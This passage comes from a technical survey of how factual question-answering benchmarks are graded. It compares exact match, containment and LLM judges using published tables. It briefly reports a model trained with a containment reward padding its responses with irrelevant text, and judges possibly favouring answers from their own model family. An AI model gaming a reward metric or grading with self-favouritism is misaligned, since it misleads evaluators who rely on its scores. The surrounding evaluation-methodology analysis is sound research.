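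The ranking also changes with the grading method. By exact match, EMDR² comes first and the two InstructGPT runs come last. Human graders rank few-shot InstructGPT first and the zero-shot run joint fourth. FiD-KD comes first under BEM and the GPT-4 judge, while the InstructGPT judge ranks zero-shot InstructGPT first, giving its own answers the highest score.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they order every pair of systems the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely. The agreement with people was:

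| Measure | Kendall's τ with people |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.23 |
| Token F1 | 0.37 |
| BEM | 0.70 |
| InstructGPT judge | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 judge | 0.79 |

The low figure for exact match comes mostly from the two InstructGPT runs. The twelve systems make 66 pairs, and by the published accuracies, exact match and human graders rank 24 of those pairs in opposite order. Seventeen of the 24 include an InstructGPT run. Among the ten other systems, τ is about 0.65. So exact match ranked systems with similar answering styles tolerably well, but became unreliable when a model with a different style was added.

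### What exact match missed

Exact match rejected 493 of the answers that people accepted. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
| Question with more valid answers than the list has | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
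| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "Mestizos" as Mexico's largest ethnic group, with "K'iche" as the reference |

Many of the mismatches in the top row are trivial. Of the 493, 11.4% differ from the reference by an added or missing word or two, 10.1% are full sentences that contain the reference verbatim, and 9.3% use a variant of a name.

The gap between exact match and human judgment overstates how badly string matching tests equivalence, because the annotators used a search engine to decide whether an answer was true, not whether it matched the reference. About a third of the 493 failed because the reference list was incomplete or wrong or the question was ambiguous, and a perfect test of equivalence would have rejected many of those too. Whether the 15% with a different level of detail should pass depends on the benchmark's rule. Only the failures in the top row, about half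 the total, are clearly due to comparing strings.

Of the 493 answers, BEM still rejected 217, the InstructGPT judge 149 and the GPT-4 judge 137. These automatic graders accepted most of the answers that differed in wording or detail, but did little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong.

Model-based judges also accept errors that exact match would have rejected. People marked 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's 301 answers as wrong, and 47 of these contained unsupported claims, typically in a long and confident statement. For instance, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, the model named Jack Nicholson and added plenty of detail, but he won in 1976. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

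This makes the InstructGPT judge less accurate than its total suggests. It accepted 232 answers and people accepted 215, a difference of less than 6 percentage points. But at least 30 of the 232 were wrong, so the judge accepted at most 202 of the right answers and rejected at least 13. The totals are close because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out.

String matching can be made less strict by using regular expressions, which are patterns that cover several ways of writing an answer. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the comparison on 444 questions from CuratedTREC, whose reference answers take this form. The resulting ranking agreed with the human one except on the two InstructGPT runs, but measured accuracy was still about 10 points too low on average. A hand-built system from 2002 ranked above both InstructGPT runs under pattern matching and below them under human grading. Someone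 also has to write the patterns, and can only cover the phrasings they think of.

### The same problem with current models

The models in that comparison are now obsolete, but exact match has the same effect on newer ones. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 model configurations on about 6,000 riddles that native speakers had written in their own languages. A script accepted exact matches, ignoring only capitalization, and native speakers or a pair of LLM judges graded nearly everything else. Exact match missed about 47% of the correct responses.

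Weaker models generally gained more from the review relative to their exact-match scores, so exact match had exaggerated the gaps between models. Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking moved from fifth place to third. In the NQ-Open comparison, by contrast, exact match had put the best system second from last. The direction of the bias depends on which systems happen to phrase answers like the references, so no standard correction can remove it.

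Sekharan and colleagues found that the top two models switched places when answers that failed exact match could still earn credit. On 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7 by exact match and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2. An LLM judge then rated each non-matching answer to an answerable question from 0 to 1 for equivalence with the reference answers. With that credit added, Claude scored 92.8 and Gemini 91.7.

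They also fine-tuned three open-weight models on SQuAD's training questions, which raised exact match by 21 to 34 points. The smallest, Llama 3 8B, went from 56.9 to 90.9 and overtook Claude and Gemini. More than half of its gain came from learning to decline unanswerable questions, but it also matched a reference on 94% of the answerable ones, compared with 79% for Claude. Training probably taught it where SQuAD's annotators tend to start and stop copying, since a model this small is unlikely to read a paragraph better than Claude Opus 4.6. Sekharan and colleagues did not run the judge on the fine-tuned models' answers, so we can't tell from their figures whether this explanation is right.

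### When exact match is the right choice

Exact match works well when there is only one acceptable way to write the answer, as with multiple-choice letters, yes-or-no answers and product codes. This is also the case for any test that takes every answer from a fixed vocabulary, such as the software half of *Quasar*.

Outputs with no standard form can sometimes be given one. *Less Is More* (2026) tested models that write queries for analysing program code. When Qwen 72B wrote the queries directly, 26.7% matched the reference query, but 43.3% returned the right result when executed. The gap was smaller when the model only filled in a specification and a fixed program turned it into a query, because the program wrote each specification in only one way. If a computer can run the answer, comparing results is better than standardising the form.

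In mathematics, *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly applies exact match to the final answer extracted from a longer solution. Because related papers use other, often incompatible criteria, the paper also recomputes its results with a verifier that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions.

For ordinary factual questions, evaluators often ask the model to put a short answer in a set place and grade only that. *BOS Summary* (2026), for example, grades only the text after "Answer:" when the model reasons first. This makes long responses easier to grade, but the score then depends partly on how well the model follows formatting instructions. If the model knows the answer but puts it in the wrong place, the measured hallucination rate goes up. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) notes that smaller models often struggle with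 restrictive formats even when they have considerable knowledge.

Exact match and F1 remain common in recent work, partly because older results on the same datasets use them. Researchers also use them as training rewards because they take little compute. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) reports both for three established question-answering benchmarks, taking the best score over any listed aliases, and uses an LLM judge only for LongMemEval, where answers are more free-form. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) reports a relaxed exact match, containment and an LLM judge side by side. It describes exact match as the strictest of the three and the judge as lenient, accepting many wrong answers. Reporting both strict and lenient scores gives readers a rough idea of how much the result depends on the grader.

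Exact match can also serve as a first pass, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues and Sekharan and colleagues. Any response that matches a reference counts as correct, and only the others go to a model judge or a person. This saves money and prevents a few judging errors. For example, Kamalloo and colleagues' GPT-4 judge rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer on "Somebody's Watching Me", although the name was one of the references. The first pass is only safe if a response that matches a reference gives the same answer, so a nutrition benchmark would have to stop deleting the "A" from "vitamin A" before comparing answers.

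## Checking whether the answer contains the reference

Exact match rejects "The city's previous name was Peking." because of the words around the answer. Containment ignores those words. With *n*( ) for the normalisation, as before, the score of a response *y* is:

- containment = 1 if *n*(*g*) appears anywhere in *n*(*y*) for at least one reference *g*, otherwise 0

Bulian and colleagues count a response as equivalent to the reference only if it includes all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading. Checking for containment is a crude test of the first requirement and ignores the second, so a response that contains the reference passes whatever else it says, even if it also denies the reference.

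Token recall, the recall component of token F1, is a graded version of the containment check. It is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the response, in any order. If the reference is "8 September 2010", a response with "September 8, 2010" fails containment but has a token recall of 1. A response with "a new bridge in York" also has a token recall of 1 if the reference is "New York".

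### Why containment replaced exact match

Researchers turned to these measures when models began answering in sentences. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked where the band One Direction are from. The reference is "London, England". The answer "One Direction are from London, England" scores 0 on exact match and 0.5 on token F1, but 1 on both containment and token recall.

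They had four models answer questions from three datasets with the help of retrieved passages, and people judged 1,200 of the responses. Kendall's τ, here between each measure's scores for single responses and the human verdicts, was:

| Measure | Kendall's τ with people |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.27 |
| Token F1 | 0.40 |
| Containment | 0.53 |
| Token recall | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 judge | 0.67 |

Adlakha and colleagues used token recall for their full comparison because GPT-4 was expensive and possibly biased. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 scored 0.6 by exact match and 59.3 by token recall. FiD, a much smaller system fine-tuned on that dataset, scored 46.6 and 54.5, so which system looks better depends on the measure.

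Average token recall, like average F1, is not an accuracy, because a wrong answer can get partial credit. For example, "Manchester, England" would score 0.5 against the reference "London, England". In the hand-judged sample, token recall averaged 0.85 for right answers and 0.23 for wrong ones. People accepted 80% of the responses, while the average token recall works out at about 73%.

### Wrong answers that contain the reference

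Containment accepts all of these:

| Cause | Reference | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Edward Hopper" | "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" |
| Passing mention | "F. Scott Fitzgerald", as the author of *The Great Gatsby* | Calls Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald close friends, then names a book by Hemingway |
| Short number inside a longer one | "12" | "112" |
| List of candidates | "Peking" | "Peking or Nanjing" |
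| Reference already in the question | "Houghton", as the capital of Houghton County | Repeats "Houghton County", then gives Hancock as the county seat |

The Hopper example comes from Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, the Fitzgerald one from Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, and the Houghton one from Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*

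Matching whole words instead of characters prevents the number error and a similar error on yes-or-no questions, where "I don't know" contains the reference "no". It does not address the other four causes. Some versions of the rule add another risk by checking for a match in both directions. Tran also accepts a response that is contained in the reference, which lets "Leonardo" pass for "Leonardo da Vinci" but would also let "The Late Show" pass for "The Late Late Show with James Corden".

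How often this check accepts wrong answers depends largely on whether the reference appears in the model's input. A model answering from memory rarely mentions the right answer if it doesn't know it. But if the question, a retrieved passage or something the user said contains the reference, a wrong response can easily repeat it.

Tran tested whether models correct their mistakes when a user supplies the right answer. Mistral 7B had answered 139 questions wrongly and was still wrong when asked again. The user then gave it the answer, either as a plain statement or as a retrieved note. By containment, the model corrected 72% of its errors after the plain statement and 71% after the note. When a language model graded the full responses, the figures were 55% and 25%. Mistral tends to restate the user's answer inside a longer sentence, and sometimes that sentence rejects it. Tran still kept containment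 as the main measure because the LLM judge planned for the study had failed its validation test.

Long responses carry a similar risk. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle text and images, warns that containment inflates scores when a reasoning trace mentions the reference. For example, a model that considers five possible answers, including the reference, can still pass after picking a wrong one.

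### Right answers that don't contain it

Containment forgives extra words, but it shares most of exact match's other false rejects. Wang and colleagues sorted 100 of its errors for each of four language models. Of the 400 errors, 22 were false accepts, and the rest were right answers that it rejected:

| Cause | Share of errors | Reference | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 44% | "Photosynthesis" | "the photosynthetic process" |
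| Synonym | 20% | "Physician" | "A medical practitioner" |
| Only part of the reference | 18% | "Leonardo da Vinci" | "Leonardo" |
| Different order or format | 13% | "8 September 2010" | "September 8, 2010" |

Matching can also fail in languages with more inflection. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) describes Russian answers that failed because the name took a different ending inside a sentence. The Russian for "in Brazil", for example, doesn't contain the dictionary form of "Brazil". Other answers failed because the model spelled a foreign name in Cyrillic differently from the reference.

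*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* treats the containment score as an upper bound on string-matching scores. That is reasonable for the string rules it compares, but the containment score is not an upper bound on accuracy.

### Five systems graded by string rules and by people

Wang and colleagues' dataset, EVOUNA, shows how large these errors are in total. It contains answers from five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. Annotators removed questions whose answers change over time or whose references had severe errors, but kept references that were merely factually wrong. They then judged each answer against the references. The results are therefore better evidence about answer equivalence than Kamalloo and colleagues' comparison, in which people judged whether an answer was true.

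In the column labeled "lexical match", Wang and colleagues graded DPR + FiD, which gives short answers, by exact match, and the four language models by whether their answers contained the reference.

| System | Natural Questions, string rule | Natural Questions, people | TriviaQA, string rule | TriviaQA, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 65.4% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 89.6% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 90.2% |
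| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9% | 73.0% | 76.7% | 84.5% |
| DPR + FiD | 59.2% | 68.9% | 73.5% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 78.4% |

On Natural Questions, checking whether the answer contains the reference understates the language models' accuracy by 14 to 17 points. ChatGPT-4's measured error rate, for example, rises from 21% to 38%. On TriviaQA, the check lowers the measured accuracy of all five systems by 7 to 8 points.

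In these figures, the two rankings differ only in that DPR + FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 swap third and fourth place on Natural Questions, although Wang and colleagues describe the rankings as significantly different. The order on TriviaQA stays the same. A likely cause of the swap is that DPR + FiD learned from the dataset how its references are phrased. The mixed rules didn't cause it, because containment accepts everything that exact match accepts. Grading DPR + FiD by containment could only have raised its score and widened its lead over ChatGPT-3.5.

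Across all five systems on Natural Questions, the string rules rejected about 20% of the right answers and accepted only about 4% of the wrong ones. The false-accept rate varied by model and was about 9% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 1% for ChatGPT-4, calculated from the published precision figures.

Containment also agreed with people on 82% of Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5, the LLM judge of the time. The GPT-3.5 judge did worse on long answers.

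### When a judge reverses the order

In EVOUNA, containment mostly gets the ranking right and the level wrong. It can also get the ranking badly wrong, or at least disagree badly with a judge. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, trained models to use a search engine while reasoning, and compared them with existing methods on questions that take several steps to answer. They scored every method both by containment, which they call cover exact match, and by a GPT-4o-mini judge. These are six of the 13 methods that use GPT-4o-mini to write the answers, on the dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA:

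| Method | Containment | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ReARTeR | 55.4% | 53.4% |
| CR-Planner | 52.0% | 47.8% |
| IRCoT | 49.2% | 11.4% |
| No search | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| Standard retrieval | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| Self-Ask | 33.6% | 47.8% |

IRCoT and Self-Ask both combine search with step-by-step reasoning. IRCoT ranks third of the 13 by containment but last by the judge's scores, while Self-Ask ranks eighth by containment and joint second by the judge's scores. The containment scores suggest that IRCoT improves on answering without search by 14 points and that Self-Ask doesn't help, whereas the judge's scores suggest that Self-Ask helps by 13 points and that IRCoT does serious harm.

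The totals also give a minimum for how often the two grading methods disagreed. At least 38% of IRCoT's answers contained the reference but were rejected by the judge, and at least 14% of Self-Ask's answers were accepted without containing it.

Song and colleagues don't explain the gap. The baseline scores match those in *ReARTeR* (2025), an earlier paper that doesn't explain it either and names GPT-4o, not GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. The gap may have arisen because IRCoT's answers included reasoning that mentioned the reference without settling on it. The dataset also has comparison questions, which name both candidates, so a response that only repeats the question would pass the containment check. But the judge may have made mistakes too. Its prompt accepts an answer only if it "fully aligns" with the reference, and it could have rejected correct answers within long text. IRCoT's scores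 with Llama 3.1 8B were 33.8% and 31.2%, so the method alone doesn't produce the gap. Someone would have to read the answers to determine which grader was more accurate.

On this dataset, Song and colleagues' own models score about the same by containment as by the judge. The better one gets 63.6% by containment and 65.0% by the judge. Their training required the model to put only a short final answer between two tags, which leaves little room to mention the reference in passing. Even so, their reported 48% improvement over ReARTeR on another dataset, HotpotQA, is based on the judge and would be 40% by containment.

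### Conditions under which containment works

Datta and colleagues checked the rule by hand before using it to label hallucinations in five languages. An annotator judged 750 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 50 for each language and type of question. The share of answers on which containment agreed with the annotator was:

| Language | Capitals | Countries | Official languages | Average |
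|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| German | 80% | 90% | 94% | 88% |
| Hindi | 80% | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| Bengali | 82% | 96% | 78% | 85% |
| Urdu | 80% | 94% | 96% | 90% |

The rule was right in over 95% of the English cases, and in over 88% on average across the other languages. This is good evidence for containment, but in a favourable setting, because the prompt asked for only a brief answer, each question had a single place or language as its answer, and the model had no retrieved passages to quote. Five of the seven English errors were on questions about capitals, where the name of a county often contains the name of its seat.

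The errors could still distort a comparison between languages. Outside English, most were correct answers that the rule rejected for using a different spelling or script variant. If that holds for the Bengali questions on official languages, where the rule was wrong 22% of the time, the measured hallucination rate there could be around 20 points too high. Part of the apparent drop in knowledge from English to Bengali would then come from the grader.

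Containment is therefore a reasonable choice for grading short answers to questions whose answer is one stable, well-known name, especially when comparing models that write in a similar style. It is much riskier for reasoning traces, for conversations in which someone has already stated the answer, and for models trained to satisfy it. When Song and colleagues used containment as a training reward, the model often produced long responses with irrelevant information.

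Two precautions take almost no effort. One is to extract the final answer and search only that for the reference, matching whole words. The other is to run the matching rule on the questions before testing any model. If a question contains its own reference, a model can pass by repeating the question, so that item needs a different grader or a new wording.

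## Using a language model as the judge

Unlike a containment check, a language model can recognise that "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" rejects the reference answer, Edward Hopper, and can accept a correct answer that shares no words with the reference. LLM judges have therefore become the usual graders for factual benchmarks. Many benchmark makers start from OpenAI's SimpleQA prompt, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call the de facto standard for grading question answering in *Judging Against the Reference*.

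### The SimpleQA judge, step by step

The judge's prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the response. It leaves out the web pages that support the reference answer, so the judge can check that answer only against what it learned in training.

The judge has to choose between correct, incorrect and not attempted. Some later benchmarks add labels for cases that fit none of these. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions that models answer without a search tool. Its judge can also return "unknown" when it cannot determine whether the response and the reference agree. Cheng and colleagues found that the extra label made the judge more accurate, although the published rates suggest that well under 1% of responses receive it.

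In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use the label "partially" for an answer that is right at a different level of detail, and "other" for one the judge can't assess. They compute accuracy from only the correct and incorrect answers, so a vague answer that SimpleQA's judge might mark as wrong can be left out of the calculation.

The prompt lists 14 sample answers to a single question about the names of Barack Obama's children, sorted by label and followed by reasons. It then gives rules for numbers, omitted details and typos. The samples show how to grade cases that the label names leave unclear. For instance, a response that names both daughters but adds that it would have to double check is graded correct.

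A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lee and colleagues set it to 0, as evaluators commonly do, so that the judge always picks the most probable verdict. This makes results easier to reproduce but hides how close the decision was.

The prompt ends by asking for a single letter (A for correct, B for incorrect or C for not attempted), which a script then converts into a label. A few lines earlier, however, the prompt asks for the words themselves. If a judge replied "CORRECT" and the script took the first A, B or C it found, it would record C and count a right answer as not attempted. Counting the replies that aren't exactly one letter and checking how the script handles them would reveal such errors.

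FACTS Parametric takes three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each response and averages them, so two "correct" verdicts and one "incorrect" count as two thirds of a right answer. Averaging makes the score less noisy but doesn't change its expected value, so it doesn't correct for a lenient judge. A majority vote can make grading more or less accurate. If a judge has a 90% chance of grading a particular response correctly, a vote over three independent verdicts raises that to 97%, but if the chance is only 40%, the vote lowers it to 35%.

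### How wording and thresholds set the rate

A small change to a judge's prompt can move the result by more than the usual gap between leading models. Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of a prompt for another part of their suite, FACTS Grounding, which checks whether a long response is supported by a supplied document. That task is harder than comparing a short answer with a reference, so the effect is probably larger than it would be on SimpleQA. They had human labels for 320 responses and describe the second prompt as only slightly modified. From the precision and recall they report, the share of responses that each judge accepted works out as follows:

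| Judge | Original prompt | Modified prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 94% |

People accepted 79%. With GPT-5 as the judge, the new prompt wording raises the share of responses counted as inaccurate from 12% to 36%. It also makes three of the judges stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, so a prompt's effect on one judge doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

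Other judges give a score, and a threshold then turns the scores into a rate. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) modifies preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. It reorders the pairs so that the favoured response is never the less factual of the two. In the evaluation, GPT-4o-mini scores each response from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counts as a hallucination. By this measure, the method cut the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B from 42.4% to 8.4%.

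The hallucination rate depends on the threshold. Suppose ten responses score 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The rate is 20% if scores below 5 count as hallucinations, 30% if scores below 6 count and 50% if scores below 7 count. A mostly accurate response with one false date might well score 6, which would not count as a hallucination under the rule in the paper. Telling a judge not to be a harsh critic would have much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

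A model's average score can improve even as it hallucinates more. Ordinary preference training raised Gemma-2-9B's average from 8.00 to 8.04 but also raised its hallucination rate from 7.2% to 9.2%. Publishing the whole distribution of scores would let readers apply their own threshold.

### Judges that disbelieve the reference

A judge model also has its own knowledge, and Lee and colleagues tested what happens when that knowledge conflicts with the reference answer. They took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one, which was either another answer of the same type from the same dataset (a random swap) or a believable mistake written by GPT-5 (a plausible swap).

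Each question came with two responses, one giving the original answer and one giving the wrong answer. The judges had the SimpleQA prompt, so they were supposed to accept whichever response matched the reference they saw and reject the other. Accuracy is the share of these verdicts that they got right. These are seven of the 13 judges on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Original reference | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
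|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 95.7% |

(The original-reference figures come from the random-swap test. "Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they answer.)

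GPT-4o's verdicts were far from random, even though its 49.8% accuracy is about what guessing would produce. It accepted only 14.0% of the responses that matched the wrong reference and rejected 85.5% of the true answers that contradicted that reference. In effect, it usually required an answer to match the reference and also be true, which is impossible when the reference is false. The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B was only somewhat more accurate, and it made the opposite kind of error. It accepted 92.7% of the responses that matched the wrong reference but rejected only 24.0% of the true ones. A question with a bad reference would therefore count against nearly every model if GPT-4o were the judge, while the small Qwen judge would mark few models wrong on it.

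Several results support the explanation that judges fall back on what they learned in training. Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered differently from the dataset and used the judge's answer as the new reference. On NQ-Open, the drop in accuracy from changing the reference almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer. Accuracy fell further when the wrong reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It also fell further on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which models presumably learn less strongly.

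Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in the judge's written reasoning. They read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had graded correctly at first but incorrectly when asked to reason before answering. In all 50, its reasoning overrode the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer had been swapped for the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong, gave Shere Khan as the right answer and rejected the response that matched the reference.

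Random swaps probably exaggerate the practical problem. Real reference errors are more likely to be a nearby date or a former office-holder than an actor in place of a tiger, and a judge might reasonably treat an absurd reference as a data error. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22 points instead of 49 on SciQ, and by 8 points on FreshQA, which includes many questions about changing facts.

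### Whether better models solve the problem

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models grow, and they call it a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their evidence is that Qwen-2.5-32B lost 30 points on NQ-Open with random swaps, while the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B lost 24. But GPT-5 lost only 3 points on the same test and 2 on SciQ, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental limitation.

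Thinking seems to matter more than size, and it cut the loss for Qwen-3-30B on NQ-Open from 29 points to 7. Among the thinking versions, the larger Qwen model also lost less than the smaller one, which lost 15 points. So the claim holds for some families of models that answer immediately, but not for capability in general. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and stronger judges are now available, so the problem is most relevant to older scores and to evaluators who still use a cheap or older judge.

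Asking an older model to reason is not a substitute. With random swaps on SciQ, different prompts changed GPT-4o's loss of accuracy as follows:

| Prompt | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA prompt | 48.7 |
| With an instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 |
| With examples of swapped references | 49.2 |
| With reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 |
| With a majority vote over reasoned verdicts | 65.4 |
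| Prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues | 74.3 |

The explicit instruction helps, and it adds only one paragraph to the prompt. Reasoning increased the loss for random swaps but reduced it for plausible ones, from 22.0 points to 17.8. Voting barely changed the result for random swaps, because the judge made the same mistake each time.

In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 53.5% of the plausible wrong answers on SciQ even when it had the right reference. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each accepted about 1%. If the small judge had that false-accept rate on a real test, a model that was right 60% of the time would score about 81%. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 15.5% of the wrong answers when they were random swaps, so a check that uses only obviously wrong answers can make a judge look more reliable than it is.

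### When overriding a reference is a virtue

Lee and colleagues treat every override as a failure because they told the judges to grade against the reference. That standard is right if a test deliberately uses false premises, or if the reference is newer than the judge's training data. It is less clearly right if the aim is to estimate how often a model tells the truth and the reference may be outdated.

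The effect could be large for a strong model, since half of the answers marked wrong in SimpleQA's final check failed because of defects in the benchmark. A well-informed judge could have marked some of these correct, but probably not those where reputable sources disagreed.

However, when a judge overrides the references, the score depends on the judge's own knowledge, and a one-letter reply doesn't show that this has happened. The judge may also be wrong, as when Kamalloo and colleagues' GPT-4 judge rejected "Jermaine Jackson", which was a listed reference.

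A better arrangement is to have the judge grade strictly by the reference and separately flag any reference that appears false. A person can then check the flagged references, correct any that are wrong and regrade every model. This uses the judge to find errors in the references while still grading every model against the same ones.

### Grading the same response ten times

To find weaknesses in the SimpleQA prompt, Haas and colleagues collected responses from several models and had the judge grade each one ten times. They set the judge's temperature to 2.0, a high setting that makes less probable verdicts more common, and then read the responses whose grades varied most.

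Four patterns kept recurring. In two of them, the judge wavered between correct and incorrect:

- The response gives the right answer but adds information or corrects an assumption in the question, like the one about the governor of Assam.
- The response gives a number close to the reference. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference is 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour.

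In the other two, the judge couldn't settle whether the model had attempted an answer:

- The response says that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find. Asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer, a model replied that it could find no such player.
- The response is a soft refusal or disputes the question. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show never gives a number. The reference is 7.

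In these last two patterns, marking a response as incorrect instead of not attempted raises the hallucination rate but leaves accuracy unchanged. Haas and colleagues added more examples of such non-answers to the prompt so that the judge would consistently mark them as not attempted. With the new rules on numbers, extra information and commitment to one answer, the prompt grew from 963 words to 1,124.

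This test is inexpensive and needs no human labels until the reading stage, so it is a good way to revise any judge prompt. But it only finds cases where the judge's verdict changes between runs. A judge can return the same wrong verdict ten times, so the test might miss errors like GPT-4o's rejections of answers that matched a swapped reference. To find those errors, someone has to read a random sample of the stable verdicts too.

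### Agreement between judges

Using a second judge is another way to look for errors. Calderon and colleagues graded about 4.5 million responses from 13 models with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a prompt adapted from SimpleQA. They had GPT-5 regrade 4,160 of the responses, and the two judges agreed on 98.2% of them.

That leaves about 75 disagreements. In most of them, Gemini had chosen "partially" or "other" and GPT-5 had chosen a definite label. For example, one model answered a question about who built a certain town by saying that its people did. Gemini labeled this answer "other" and GPT-5 labeled it "incorrect". Some disagreements arose because GPT-5 graded more strictly. It rejected "approximately 160 million" for iPhone sales of 159.2 million, and a response that credited the right person with discovering a circuit when the question was who developed it.

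Calderon and colleagues read the disagreements and usually sided with Gemini, which they found unsurprising because they had tuned the prompt on it. They conclude that their results don't depend on the choice of judge, partly because the analysis excludes responses graded "partially" or "other". But a response that one judge excludes and the other marks wrong does change the accuracy. The judges disagreed so rarely, though, that the effect on the overall results must be small.

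The task also partly explains the high agreement. The models were told to give only a short answer, which is usually easy to compare with a short reference. A difference of 1.8% can still matter when comparing two very accurate models, especially if the disagreements are concentrated in one model's answers.

Cheng and colleagues compared their Gemini judge with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and found the same relative trends and rankings. They kept the single judge because it was simpler to maintain. The comparison was useful because Gemini models hold the top two places on FACTS Parametric, and a judge may give higher scores to answers from its own model family. The panel makes it less likely that favouritism explains the ranking, though one of its three members was the original judge. The comparison doesn't show whether the absolute scores are right, because a panel that graded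 every model more leniently could produce the same ranking.

### Answers with a known amount of error

Evaluators can test judges on answers whose errors are already known, instead of comparing the judges with one another. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 questions from Natural Questions with paragraph-length answers. A language model wrote a faithful paraphrase of each answer, then four versions with progressively more errors. One answer gives July 4, 1776 as the date the United States declared independence from Britain. The first altered version changes the date to August 5, and the last also names Spain as the former ruler.

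Six open-weight models scored all 500 answers against the references. A good judge should give lower scores as the errors accumulate, so the ideal Kendall's τ between score and error level is −1. Gharsallah and colleagues compared these judges with pipelines that split the response and the reference into separate claims, check the claims one by one and combine the results. The pipelines were more sensitive to the added errors:

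| Method | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Six LLM judges | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splitting claims, with a small classifier to check them | −0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini in the RAGAS pipeline | −0.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B splitting claims, with the same classifier | −0.96 |

The two Llama rows are the most informative because they use the same language model. They suggest that checking claims separately helps, at least for long answers. But the test suits the pipelines, which count individual facts, because its makers added errors by changing individual facts. The experiments also come from a 2025 workshop paper and include no thinking models, so they are weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would do as a judge.

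A judge's ability to order error levels correctly also does not guarantee good verdicts on short answers. In the independence example, the question is who the United States won its independence from. If the reference were "Britain", SimpleQA's revised rule would accept the paraphrase and the first three altered versions, since all four name Britain. A judge that gave those four answers the same grade would be following its instructions, but would look insensitive in this test.

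### What the verdicts can hide

As the independence example shows, a response can name Britain, get the date wrong by five years and still count as fully correct. Checking each claim in a sample of the accepted responses would give a separate estimate of such errors, and of unsupported claims like those Kamalloo and colleagues' judges accepted.

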